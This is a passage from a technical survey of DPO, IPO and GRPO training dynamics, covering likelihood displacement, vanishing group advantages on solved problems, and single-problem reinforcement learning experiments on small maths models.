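| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

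In every row, the preferred token already had most of the probability before DPO began. The third row is harmless because the tokens that gained probability mean the same thing as the preferred one. In the other rows, some of the probability went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning. The experiment's deliberately small size makes it good evidence about the cause, because it rules out explanations that depend on long answers or on conflicts between training examples.

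With longer answers, DPO can also move probability towards answers that repeat the words that distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one. Fisch and colleagues found this in a simple model that ignores word order. Suppose the vocabulary has four words ("the", "cat", "sat", "ran") and the model draws three words independently, at first with equal chances. Training it to prefer "the cat sat" to "the cat ran" raises the logit of "sat" and lowers that of "ran". Once each logit has moved by 2, the probability of "the cat ran" has fallen from 1.6% to 0.016%. But the probability of "the cat sat" has also fallen, from 1.6% to 0.9%, while that of "sat sat sat" has risen to 47%.

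The effect can also undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the problem to pairs whose two answers have similar hidden vectors. To measure similarity, they sum the hidden vectors over each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. Removing the pairs with the highest values prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than the common remedy of adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer.

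### Giving the gap a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the infinite gap to the way the Bradley-Terry model converts preferences into rewards. The reward gap is the log-odds of the preference, so raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the preference probability itself, which can't exceed 1. The loss for a pair becomes

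(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ is the KL coefficient. As with squared error in classification, the push stops at a finite target, here h = 1/(2τ).

Unlike β in DPO, τ determines where training ends. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so a rejected answer that starts at even odds ends up at 0.7%. With τ = 0.2 the target is 2.5 and the rejected answer ends up at 7.6%.

One drawback is that every pair gets the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) observes that this strengthens the signal on pairs whose answers are nearly equal in quality and weakens it on pairs where one answer is much better. The common target can also make additional evidence counterproductive. Suppose the data contain two comparisons, B beats A and C beats B. IPO then places C above A by twice the target. Fisch and colleagues show that adding the implied third comparison, C beats A, shrinks this distance to 4/3 of the target, because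 IPO also pulls the new pair toward a distance of only one target.

As in classification, lowering the target probability to 95% with label smoothing stops the push at βh ≈ 2.9. This limit can be very loose. With β = 0.1, h can reach 29, which multiplies the odds by about six trillion. IPO with τ = 0.1 multiplies them by only 148.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, instead adjust the labels during training so that the gradient fades on pairs they consider untrustworthy. Their full method beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, but it also changes the objective in other ways, so the gain can't be credited to the label adjustment alone.

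Reward-model distillation gives each pair its own target. Fisch and colleagues first train a reward model on the preference data, then train the policy with a squared loss so that βh matches the difference between the reward model's two scores. If the scores are 3.0 and 1.8, the loss stops pushing βh once it reaches 1.2. IPO is the special case in which the preferred answer always scores 1 and the rejected one 0, apart from how the coefficient is scaled. Any inflation in the scores carries over to the targets, so a reward model trained for too long on single labels would set targets that are finite but far too high.

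Early stopping leaves the loss unchanged and limits how far h grows. It stops training on all pairs at the same time, but Fisch and colleagues note that pairs with similar answers can degenerate quickly while more distinct pairs still need training. Hu and colleagues prove that once early stopping or weight decay restricts the policy, the derivation that connects DPO to reward maximization no longer strictly holds. The loss may still work well, but it needs another justification.

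### How the finite targets perform

A finite target stops the gap from growing forever, but it doesn't fix the other two problems. Jiang and colleagues point out that IPO also constrains only the ratio of the two probabilities. Razin and colleagues saw similar likelihood displacement when they repeated their one-prompt experiments with IPO.

A finite target also doesn't correct a wrong label. Rashidinejad and Tian criticize earlier arguments about DPO for relying on unbounded rewards, and study a case where all the parameters stay between 0 and 1. The data cover the best of three possible answers well but contain very little on a poor one. If the true reward gap is 1, a rater will still prefer the poor answer 27% of the time. They prove that in some such cases, DPO and IPO both lose more than 0.15 of expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least about 10%. The failure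 comes from relying on a single unlucky label, not from any parameter going to infinity.

Fisch and colleagues compared the losses most directly, by training a small language model to summarize online posts. They labelled all the pairs with a separate reward model so that they could measure success exactly, and selected training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The reward model tended to score longer summaries higher. When shorter summaries won more often in the training set, or the split was even, all the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO. But a version of DPO with an extra KL term, which also has a finite optimum, did no better than the distillation methods. This suggests that the quality of the target matters more than whether it is finite.

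On data without an artificial bias, plain DPO did about as well as the distilled policies. In a test of helpfulness judged by another language model, a policy distilled from one reward model won 48.2% of comparisons against DPO and lost 48.2%. A policy distilled from five reward models won 49.7% and lost 46.9%. Tuning helped these DPO runs. In the summarization experiments, Fisch and colleagues tried seven values of β between 0.01 and 100 and used validation data to choose among the trained policies. A loss with no finite optimum can produce a good policy if someone picks a suitable β and stops training in time.

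In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several policies on separate parts of the preference data and combine them by a worst-case rule that favours answers on which the policies agree. They prove that, for policies that store a separate probability for every answer, the data need to cover only one good policy well, whereas the guarantees for DPO require coverage of every policy that training might produce. Splitting the data also limits the damage from an unlucky label, because it can directly influence only the policy trained on the part of the data that contains it.

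## Group-relative training on problems the model already solves

A preference pair keeps its rejected answer however good the policy becomes, so the loss can always push that answer's probability lower. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong checker instead trains on new answers generated by the policy. Once the policy stops making mistakes on a problem, all its answers earn the same reward.

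This matters most in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it doesn't need a second network.

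### Why eight right answers cancel out

For a group of G answers with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − r̄)/s,

where r̄ is the mean of the rewards and s is their standard deviation. Suppose the policy answers 17 × 6 eight times and writes 102 every time. Each reward is 1 and the mean is 1, so every numerator is 1 − 1 = 0. The standard deviation is zero too, and the software adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero. All eight advantages are therefore exactly zero, and the reward term does nothing. Under PPO the same eight answers could still have an effect. If the second network predicted a reward of 0.99, each answer would have an advantage of 0.01.

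With seven right answers and one wrong one, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each right answer has an advantage of about 0.38, and the wrong one has an advantage of −2.65. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they do in every group.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so training also makes the correct steps of a wrong answer less likely. In *EP-GRPO* (2026), Yu, Li and colleagues had a language model judge the individual steps of answers to 500 maths problems without seeing whether the final result was right. It judged 51.5% of the steps in wrong answers to be correct and 6.6% of the steps in right answers to be wrong. GRPO reinforced those wrong steps along with the rest.

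### The average push near the ceiling

A group of right answers produces no push, but the next group might contain a mistake. To find the average over many groups, take the two-answer model again, with logit z and probability p of the right answer. Let m be the fraction of right answers in one group, and leave out the division by s for now. A right answer has advantage 1 − m, and its log-probability rises with z at a rate of 1 − p. A wrong answer has advantage −m and a rate of −p. The push on z, averaged over the group, is

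m(1 − m)(1 − p) + (1 − m)(−m)(−p) = m(1 − m).

The policy's true accuracy p has dropped out. Only the group's own score matters, and the push is zero when m is 0 or 1. Since the average of m² over many groups is p² + p(1 − p)/G, the average push is

p − p² − p(1 − p)/G = (1 − 1/G)p(1 − p).

A baseline equal to the true average reward would give p(1 − p). Using the group mean as the baseline gives slightly less, (1 − 1/G) times that value, because the mean includes each answer's own reward. Mishra and colleagues find the same factor in the variance of the advantages.

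GRPO normally divides by s, which for a right-or-wrong reward is √(m(1 − m)). The push from one group then becomes √(m(1 − m)). When p is close to 1, almost every group that contains a mistake contains exactly one. Such groups occur with a probability of about G(1 − p), and each pushes with a strength of √(G − 1)/G. The average is therefore close to

(1 − p)√(G − 1).

The table compares these averages with the cross-entropy push on a correct answer, 1 − p, for groups of eight.

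| p | Cross-entropy | Group mean as baseline | Also divided by s | Groups that contain a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1000 | 0.0788 | 0.209 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.026 | 7.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 0.0026 | 0.8% |

The fourth column sums over all possible groups. At p = 0.9, its value is below the approximation of 0.26 because many groups contain two or more mistakes. Software that divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation gives values about 6% lower.

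All three pushes shrink roughly in proportion to the failure rate. So on average, GRPO keeps raising the logit z of a nearly solved problem, and it grows as the logarithm of training time, as it does under cross-entropy. Dividing by s makes GRPO's average push about 2.6 times as strong as cross-entropy's.

The timing differs, though. At p = 0.999, cross-entropy pushes with a strength of 0.001 at every step, while GRPO does nothing for about 125 groups and then pushes with a strength of 0.33. That push is just as strong when the policy fails once in ten thousand attempts as when it fails once in ten. A batch of 128 problems at p = 0.999 would contain about one mistake on average, and the whole reward term would come from that one answer.

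Larger groups are more likely to include a rare mistake. According to *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026), a group of G answers, each right with probability p, contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. At p = 0.99, this is 2% for groups of two, 7.7% for groups of eight and 47% for groups of 64.

Yu and colleagues counted the groups in which every answer got the same reward during a GRPO run on MATH, a collection of competition problems. With eight answers per group, these made up 53.6% of all groups early in training and 61.8% late. The count includes groups in which every answer was wrong, so it doesn't measure reward saturation alone.

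### Vanishing gradients at both ends

The 2023 theorem by Razin and colleagues, which limits the reward gradient by the spread of rewards, applies near the floor as well as near the ceiling. For rewards between −1 and 1, the full bound is

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6Lγσ^(2/3).

Here V is the expected reward for one prompt, L is the length of the answer in tokens, γ is the sensitivity of the logits to the weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. In the two-answer model, the gradient on z is p(1 − p), which equals σ², so it vanishes faster than the bound requires. At both 99% and 1% accuracy, the gradient is about 0.01, while σ^(2/3) is about 0.21.

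The theorem doesn't cover the division by s, which offsets part of the loss. In an infinitely large group, the push would be σ, or about 0.1 at 99% accuracy. In groups of eight, the push averages only 0.026, because most of these groups contain no mistake and there is nothing to rescale.

A vanishing gradient matters little when accuracy is near 100%, because a model at 99% has only one percentage point left to gain. But a vanishing gradient can stop learning altogether when accuracy is near zero. Suppose the two-answer model starts at p = 0.001 and follows the exact gradient in very small steps, with t again the number of steps times the learning rate. Training with cross-entropy brings p to 0.5 at t ≈ 7.9, while maximizing the expected reward takes until t ≈ 1,013. Razin and colleagues prove a similar gap for linear models with unrelated inputs. Reinforcement learning takes time of at least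 order 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation at the start, while supervised training takes only about ln(1/σ).

Poor sampling could also explain slow learning on hard prompts, so the researchers tested tasks with few possible answers, where they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained image and text classifiers on deliberately misleading labels, then rewarded the classifiers for choosing the correct labels. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on examples that started with little reward variation, while supervised training quickly succeeded on the same examples.

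The usual adjustments barely helped on NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset with many such prompts. The default recipe reached a test reward of 0.116, and the best of nine runs with a higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature or an entropy bonus reached 0.118. A round of supervised training beforehand raised the reward to 0.544.

### Training only on solved problems

Yang and colleagues selected about 4,300 MATH problems that the starting model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, two of Alibaba's open-weight models, on these problems for two passes through the data, with groups of eight answers per problem. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks of maths, general reasoning and instruction following.

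| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| Plain GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Supervised training on an 8B model's solutions | 27.51 | 35.62 |
| GRPO with rephrased problems | 27.41 | 37.35 |
| GRPO with irrelevant information added to problems | 28.05 | 39.26 |
| GRPO with a higher sampling temperature | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| GRPO with negative rollouts | 31.53 | 41.22 |
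| GRPO with an added reward-model score | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| GRPO with an added score for reasoning quality | 30.01 | 38.23 |
| GRPO with an added score for diversity | 27.97 | 35.11 |

Most of these results come from single runs, so small differences mean little. When Yang and colleagues repeated plain GRPO on the smaller model with three random seeds, the average score ranged from 28.93 to 29.74.

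Plain GRPO improved the 4B model by three points, although the data should have produced almost no advantages. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 13.1% to 27.4%. The gain most likely came from the model's occasional mistakes during training. If its true accuracy on the selected problems averaged 98%, about 15% of the groups, or 19 in a batch of 128, would contain a mistake. The KL penalty can't easily explain the gain, because it only pulls the policy back towards the starting model.

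Yang and colleagues supplied the missing mistakes deliberately, with negative rollouts. They prompted the policy to solve each problem like a student with one subtle but plausible misconception, and put two of these wrong solutions into each group of eight. This beat plain GRPO by 2.6 points on the smaller model and 2.5 on the larger one. On the smaller model, the advantage held across three seeds, with an average of 32.0 against 29.4 for plain GRPO.

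The results depended heavily on the quality of the wrong answers. When Yang and colleagues took a correct solution and changed only the final answer, the groups again contained both rewards, but the average fell to 27.70 on the smaller model and 33.38 on the larger one. The larger model's AIME 2025 score dropped to 4.0%, far below that of the untrained model. This is consistent with how GRPO assigns credit. Every token of the altered solution gets a negative advantage, so training makes the correct reasoning less likely because the final answer is wrong.

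Negative rollouts also helped when only 40% of the training problems were already solved, raising the average from 37.97 to 39.78. The gain over plain GRPO was smaller on a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which went from 24.97 to 25.63.

The three added scores give different rewards to answers that are all correct, and dividing by s can magnify even small differences between those rewards. Only the reward-model score gave a clear gain on the 4B model.

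### Restored pressure without new information

All of these methods change the problems, the answers or the scores. Yang and colleagues also tried restoring the push alone, with a method they call zero-padding. They add k imaginary answers with a reward of 0 to a group of right answers before computing the mean and standard deviation. The imaginary answers contain no text, so training has nothing to push down. Each of the G real answers gets the same positive advantage:

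A = √(k(G + k − 1)/(G(G + k))).

Zero-padding therefore directly tests whether saturated training suffers simply from a lack of pressure. If it does, a larger k should help more. The table shows the results for the 4B model, which averaged 35.76 and scored 13.1% on AIME 2025 without further training.

| Imaginary zeros (k) | Advantage of each right answer | Average score | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
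| 0 (plain GRPO) | 0 | 38.74 | 27.4% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 36.60 | 19.3% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 32.90 | 11.9% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 35.87 | 23.1% |
| 8 | 0.97 | 32.36 | 3.7% |

Every version did worse than plain GRPO, and two of those in the table left the model clearly worse than no training at all. The smaller 1.7B model did better with zero-padding. It averaged 29.15 with k = 2, which is within the range of the plain GRPO runs, and 30.70 with k = 3, about a point above the best of them. The evidence that zero-padding helped this model therefore comes mainly from one run.

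The extra pressure probably does so little good because it is weak. In the two-answer model, when all the sampled answers are right, zero-padding pushes z with strength A(1 − p). At p = 0.99 and k = 2, this is 0.0047, less than a fifth of the average push that plain GRPO already gets from occasional mistakes.

But a language model can write many different right answers to one problem, and zero-padding raises the probability of whichever ones the model happened to sample. These random pushes cancel out among equally good answers over many groups, but not within a single update, where they can be as large as the pushes in an ordinary GRPO step. Zero-padding therefore adds a lot of noise along with a weak signal.

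With negative rollouts, a group of six right and two wrong answers gives each right answer an advantage of 0.54 under the same formula, close to the 0.58 that zero-padding gives with k = 3. Yet the 4B model averaged 41.22 with negative rollouts and 35.87 with zero-padding. The main difference is that negative rollouts also lower the probability of real text that contains a mistake.

### The disagreement over Mixed-CUTS

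Another way to get mistakes is to make the policy take less likely paths. *Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sampling rule called CUTS. After the first five tokens of an answer, CUTS takes the five most likely next tokens, drops any with a probability below 3%, and picks one of the rest with equal probability. If the candidates have probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%, each of the first three gets a one-in-three chance. Mixed-CUTS samples half of each group of answers this way and the other half normally.

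Liang and colleagues use a standard identity to show how this restores the spread of rewards. For two halves of equal size,

total variance = ½(variance of half 1 + variance of half 2) + ¼(difference between their means)².

Suppose all eight normal answers and six of the eight CUTS answers are right. The total variance is ½(0 + 0.1875) + ¼(0.25)² ≈ 0.109, so the advantages are no longer zero. This only works if some CUTS answers are wrong. Liang and colleagues also claim that the contrast between the two kinds of answer restores the signal when every answer is right, but with a right-or-wrong reward, the GRPO formula still gives zero advantage in that case.

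They report large gains on the same two Qwen3 models. Yang and colleagues confirmed an improvement on the 1.7B model, where Mixed-CUTS averaged 30.91 against 28.93 for plain GRPO. On the 4B model, it averaged less than GRPO, 36.79 against 38.74. The contrast is greatest on AIME 2025.

| Qwen3-4B | Liang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | The whole MATH training set | About 4,300 that the model solved 8 out of 8 times |
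| Answers per group | 16 | 8 |
| Longest answer allowed | 12,000 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| AIME 2025, no further training | 21.5% | 13.1% |
| AIME 2025, plain GRPO | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| AIME 2025, Mixed-CUTS | 41.7% | 10.7% |

The untrained model already scores eight points higher in the first study, so the evaluations differ. The length limit may be one reason the studies disagree. In the 4B run by Liang and colleagues, the average answer was more than 1,800 tokens long under Mixed-CUTS, compared with about 1,200 under plain GRPO. A limit of 4,096 tokens could easily cut off long solutions to competition problems. The two studies agree on the 1.7B model, for which they used similar limits of 5,000 and 4,096 tokens.

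The training data could matter too. In Liang and colleagues' evaluation, the 4B model solved 82.5% of the MATH test problems before training, so their training set probably contained many problems that the model sometimes or always failed. On those problems, an unusual path can lead to a right answer that the policy would otherwise miss. When the model already solves a problem, CUTS mostly adds failures, which come from choices the policy would rarely make on its own. Neither study varied these factors separately, so the cause remains open.

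Mixed-CUTS is also sensitive to its settings on the smaller model. Lowering the probability threshold to 1%, or widening the choice to nine tokens, brought its AIME 2025 score slightly below plain GRPO's.

For the 4B model, harder training problems made a bigger difference than the sampling rule. When Liang and colleagues replaced MATH with 17,000 more difficult problems, plain GRPO scored 54.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 41.7% for Mixed-CUTS on the easier data. Using Mixed-CUTS on the harder set added only another 1.9 points.

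### Dropping or reshaping groups with equal rewards

Many training recipes discard groups in which all the rewards are equal. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, calls its version dynamic sampling. The system samples a group of answers for each prompt, drops the group if its answers are all right or all wrong, and continues with new prompts until the batch is full. Without this step, the number of all-correct prompts kept rising during training, so each batch contained fewer useful ones. Dynamic sampling let the model reach the same performance in fewer steps.

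Dynamic sampling replaces solved problems with groups that have a reward signal, which makes each update less noisy. It also removes the solved problems' KL and entropy terms, so it creates no pressure on those problems. If 61.8% of groups have equal rewards, as in the late phase measured by Yu and colleagues, a full batch contains about 2.6 times as many groups with a reward signal as it would without dynamic sampling.

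Discarding groups requires extra sampling. If the model were 99% accurate on every problem, the software would have to sample about 13 groups for every one it kept. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training much, because a few very long answers usually take up most of the generation time.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling for concentrating training on problems of medium difficulty, since it tends to drop nearly solved and nearly impossible ones. Its method gives harder prompts more attempts. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling held back further improvement once accuracy had peaked, around step 75. The paper attributes this to the removal of correct answers from the comparison, but that explanation doesn't fit the published DAPO rule, which drops whole groups.

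*Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) keeps the prompts and raises the sampling temperature for each one according to its history. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher value makes unlikely choices more common. In the two-answer model, a temperature of 1.5 lowers the accuracy of sampled answers from 99% to 95.5% and raises the share of groups with a mistake from 7.7% to 31%. The paper reports better results on several maths benchmarks. Yang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.5 for all prompts and saw a small gain on one model and a small loss on the other, so more mistakes alone may not be enough to improve results.

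*No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) keeps groups whose answers all receive the same reward and gives them an artificial advantage. If all the answers are right, every token gets a positive advantage, which is larger where the policy's entropy was higher, meaning its probability was spread more evenly over possible next tokens. Groups with mixed rewards still use the ordinary GRPO formula. Unlike zero-padding, this method distinguishes between tokens, although an all-correct group still has no wrong answer for comparison. Le and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 8.61 points over GRPO on maths benchmarks.

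An outside comparison was less favourable. In *Beyond Entropy*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was right. The entropy-based method averaged 60.7% over seven benchmarks, compared with 62.5% for plain GRPO and 62.3% for the untrained model. It beat GRPO by 6.7 points on AIME 2024 but trailed by 7.8 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score depends on variety as well as accuracy, so these results don't directly contradict those of Le and colleagues.

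Xu and colleagues argue that high entropy can mean either useful exploration or confusion. They instead show the model a reference answer and compare each token's probability with and without it. In an all-correct group, a token gets a positive advantage if the reference makes it more likely and a negative one if less likely. This method averaged 70.2%, but it also changes the advantages in mixed groups, so only part of the gain may come from the all-correct groups.

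Plyusov and colleagues instead weaken the push on nearly solved problems. They multiply each group's advantages by (1 − m)^γ, where m is again the fraction of right answers and γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 1, a group with one mistake in eight keeps an eighth of its normal push, and the average push at p = 0.99 falls from 0.026 to 0.0034. On Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, their method raised the share of maths problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. Single-attempt accuracy stayed the same or improved across their experiments. Their explanation is that rarer correct solutions can lose probability when training keeps reinforcing the common ones.

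## Reinforcement learning continued long after training accuracy reached its ceiling

A group of eight right answers produces no push, but a long enough run on a solved problem still contains mistakes. The best-known test of such a run is by Wang and colleagues, whose loss coefficients appear in the running example. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model from Alibaba, on a single problem for 2,000 steps. The model was getting the problem right almost every time before step 100, and they kept testing it on six maths benchmarks.

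### One problem, two thousand steps

The problem gives the pressure P of wind on a sail as P = kAV³, where A is the sail's area and V is the wind speed. One set of measurements gives k = 1/256, and the answer is then the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.699. The answer key has 12.8, which is slightly wrong. Before training, 57.8% of 128 sampled answers ended in 12.7 or 12.70 and only 6.3% in 12.8. If the checker accepted only 12.8, the model first had to learn to reproduce the key's rounding error.

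Wang and colleagues found the sail problem by first training on 1,209 problems and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied between epochs. The sail problem ranked first, and they also ran the experiment with the problem ranked thirteenth, a geometry question about a line that cuts a circle. The untrained model got that question right 21.9% of the time.

Each training batch consisted of 128 copies of the same problem, with eight sampled answers per copy. That makes 1,024 rollouts per step and about two million in the whole run. The table gives average scores on the six benchmarks. The middle row is the final score minus the reported late gain.

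| | Sail problem | Circle problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| After training accuracy levelled off | 31.6% (step 100) | 25.8% (step 500) |
| Best checkpoint | 35.0% (step 1,540) | 35.7% (step 2,000) |
| Late gain | 3.4 points | 9.9 points |

Training on all 1,209 problems gave 35.9%, hardly better than training on one. In that run, training accuracy was still below its ceiling after 2,000 steps, and test scores barely improved after step 1,000.

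The late gains are probably somewhat inflated because they are measured at the best of about 100 saved checkpoints, which was chosen using the same benchmarks as the final score. Three of the benchmarks are contests with only 30 or 40 questions, and the model answered each question eight times. Random sampling on those three alone gives the six-benchmark average a standard error of up to about 0.7 points. Chance could explain part of the 3.4-point gain but is unlikely to explain the 9.9-point gain.

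### Gibberish around a correct calculation

At step 500 the model still solved the sail problem in a few tidy lines. Around step 1,300 its solutions became longer and more varied. By step 1,860 they were long strings of multilingual fragments and code, with the correct calculation mixed in. But its answers to test problems remained readable, and it scored 74% on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test set. Wang and colleagues date the onset of this overfitting to about step 1,400 for the sail problem and step 1,800 for the circle problem, after more than a million rollouts in both cases.

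The loss contains almost nothing that would prevent gibberish. The reward depends only on the final answer, so nonsense earns full reward as long as it ends in 12.8. The entropy bonus favours uncertainty about the next token, and that uncertainty can grow without lowering the reward wherever the text doesn't affect the answer. The KL penalty counteracts this, but its coefficient is only 0.001. This explanation fits the timing, since entropy and answer length on the training problem both rose at around step 1,300 for the sail problem and step 1,700 for the circle problem. An equally long run without the entropy bonus would test the explanation.

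Test answers also changed, though less. The words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" appeared more often, especially after about step 1,250. In the run on 1,209 problems, these words became slightly less common. The late updates therefore changed how the model answered problems it had never trained on, even when its training reward could hardly rise.

### Which part of the loss did the work

Wang and colleagues repeated the sail experiment with different parts of the loss switched on. The scores below are each run's best on each benchmark. AIME 2024 is a competition with 30 problems.

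| Active parts of the loss | Training accuracy levelled off near 100% | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| Reward term | yes | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Reward term, weight decay | yes | 71.4% | 16.3% |
| Reward term, weight decay, KL penalty | yes | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| Reward term, weight decay, KL penalty, entropy bonus | yes | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| The same with the entropy bonus tripled | yes | 73.6% | 15.4% |
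| Reward term, entropy bonus | yes | 75.6% | 17.1% |
| Weight decay, KL penalty | no | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Weight decay, KL penalty, entropy bonus | no | 65.4% | 7.1% |
| Entropy bonus | no | 63.4% | 8.8% |

In the first row, every part is switched off and the model learns nothing, yet it scored 39.8% on MATH500, compared with 36.0% for the downloaded version. Wang and colleagues attribute a difference of this size to the number format in which the software saves the model. A gap of three or four points between two rows therefore may not mean much.

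The reward term alone accounts for most of the improvement. Adding weight decay lowers the score by two problems out of 500, and adding the KL penalty lowers it by three more, so neither has a detectable effect. Training with only weight decay and the KL penalty leaves the score at its starting level. The late gain therefore differs from grokking, which depends heavily on regularization such as weight decay.

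With the entropy bonus, the model solved 20 more MATH500 problems. Tripling the bonus cut that gain by six, and keeping only the reward term and the bonus gave the highest MATH500 score. The 20-problem gain would be weak evidence by itself, but the test curves also show that the average over the benchmarks hardly improved after step 150 without the bonus. Adding the bonus raised that average by 2.3 points, and increasing the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 added another 0.8.

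Training with the entropy bonus alone raised the MATH500 score from 36.0% to 63.4% within 20 steps, although nothing in the loss depended on whether an answer was right. The score then fell to zero as the output became random. It also briefly improved two other models, taking Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 57.2% in four steps and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.8% to 47.8% in ten.

The answer that earns the reward also matters. When Wang and colleagues corrected the answer key to 12.7, training with the full loss gave 73.4% on MATH500, about the same as before. With a huge number as the key, the model never found the rewarded answer and reached 64.4%, much like training on the entropy bonus alone. With 4 as the key, which is wrong but easy to guess, the model learned to answer 4 and reached only 57.0%, so rewarding a wrong answer did more harm than having no usable reward.

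### About one failure per step

At 99.9% accuracy, the 1,024 rollouts in a step contain 1.02 wrong answers on average, and about 64% of steps contain at least one. When a step contains a single wrong answer, the 127 groups without it add nothing to the reward term. At this rate, the model would produce roughly 1,500 wrong answers between steps 100 and 1,540, and only the groups containing them would contribute to the reward signal.

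Ordinary training almost never puts this much pressure on one solved problem. With 7,500 problems and batches of 128, each problem comes up about once every 59 steps. If the model makes eight attempts each time and is 99.9% accurate, it would fail a given problem about once every 7,300 steps.

Wang and colleagues explain the late signal the same way. They argue that the entropy bonus keeps the answers varied enough to cause occasional errors, and they measured a reward gradient that stayed above zero after step 100. Sampling temperature also affects the number of errors. In the two-answer model, a policy that is right 99% of the time at a temperature of 1.0 is right 99.95% of the time at 0.6, which reduces the average number of failures per step from ten to 0.5. This difference could explain why the higher temperature helped, though the gain of 0.8 points is about the size of the sampling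 noise.

It's less clear why correcting mistakes on a sail problem should improve answers about number theory. Wang and colleagues suggest that the entropy bonus makes the model try different ways of reasoning, and that the reward term then suppresses the ones that lead to a wrong answer. When they trained on just the last step of the problem, the cube root of 2,048, the average reached 30.0%, compared with 35.0% for the full problem, perhaps because there are few ways to do a one-line calculation.

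This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiments don't isolate the role of the failures. A direct test would be to train the same way but, after step 100, discard every group that contains a mistake. If the late gain disappeared, that would mean the rare failures had caused the gain.

### How much of the gain was formatting

The benchmarks credit a final answer only if the grading software can find it, normally inside a LaTeX box. The untrained model boxed its answer on about 60% of MATH500 problems. About 40% of its responses ended in repetition, which can prevent it from giving a final answer.

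Wang and colleagues measured the effect of formatting by rewarding the model for any final answer the checker could read, right or wrong. Training this way on the sail problem raised the average score across six benchmarks from 17.6% to 29.2%, two thirds of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

The late gain is harder to explain this way. The table tracks the sail run's performance on MATH500. For the last column, a second language model judged whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the text, boxed or not.

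| Step | Answers with a box | Standard score | Score without regard to the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% | 35.8% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% | 57.2% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4% | 71.8% |
| 1,300 | 96.6% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% | 74.6% |

The share of boxed answers peaked at step 60 and then slipped, while the standard score rose by another 4.2 points, or 21 problems, so better boxing can't explain that gain. The evidence is weaker for the circle problem. Its average of 25.8% at step 500 is below the 29.2% that the format reward reached on the sail problem, so some of its 9.9-point late gain could still come from better formatting.

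The models already had much of the ability that training brought out. When Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a model-written solution into the prompt of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its average score rose from 22.4% to 37.4%. Reinforcement learning on the same problem instead raised it to 40.2%. The smaller model benefited less from the worked example, reaching 25.5%, compared with 35.0% after training.

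### Other models and other tasks

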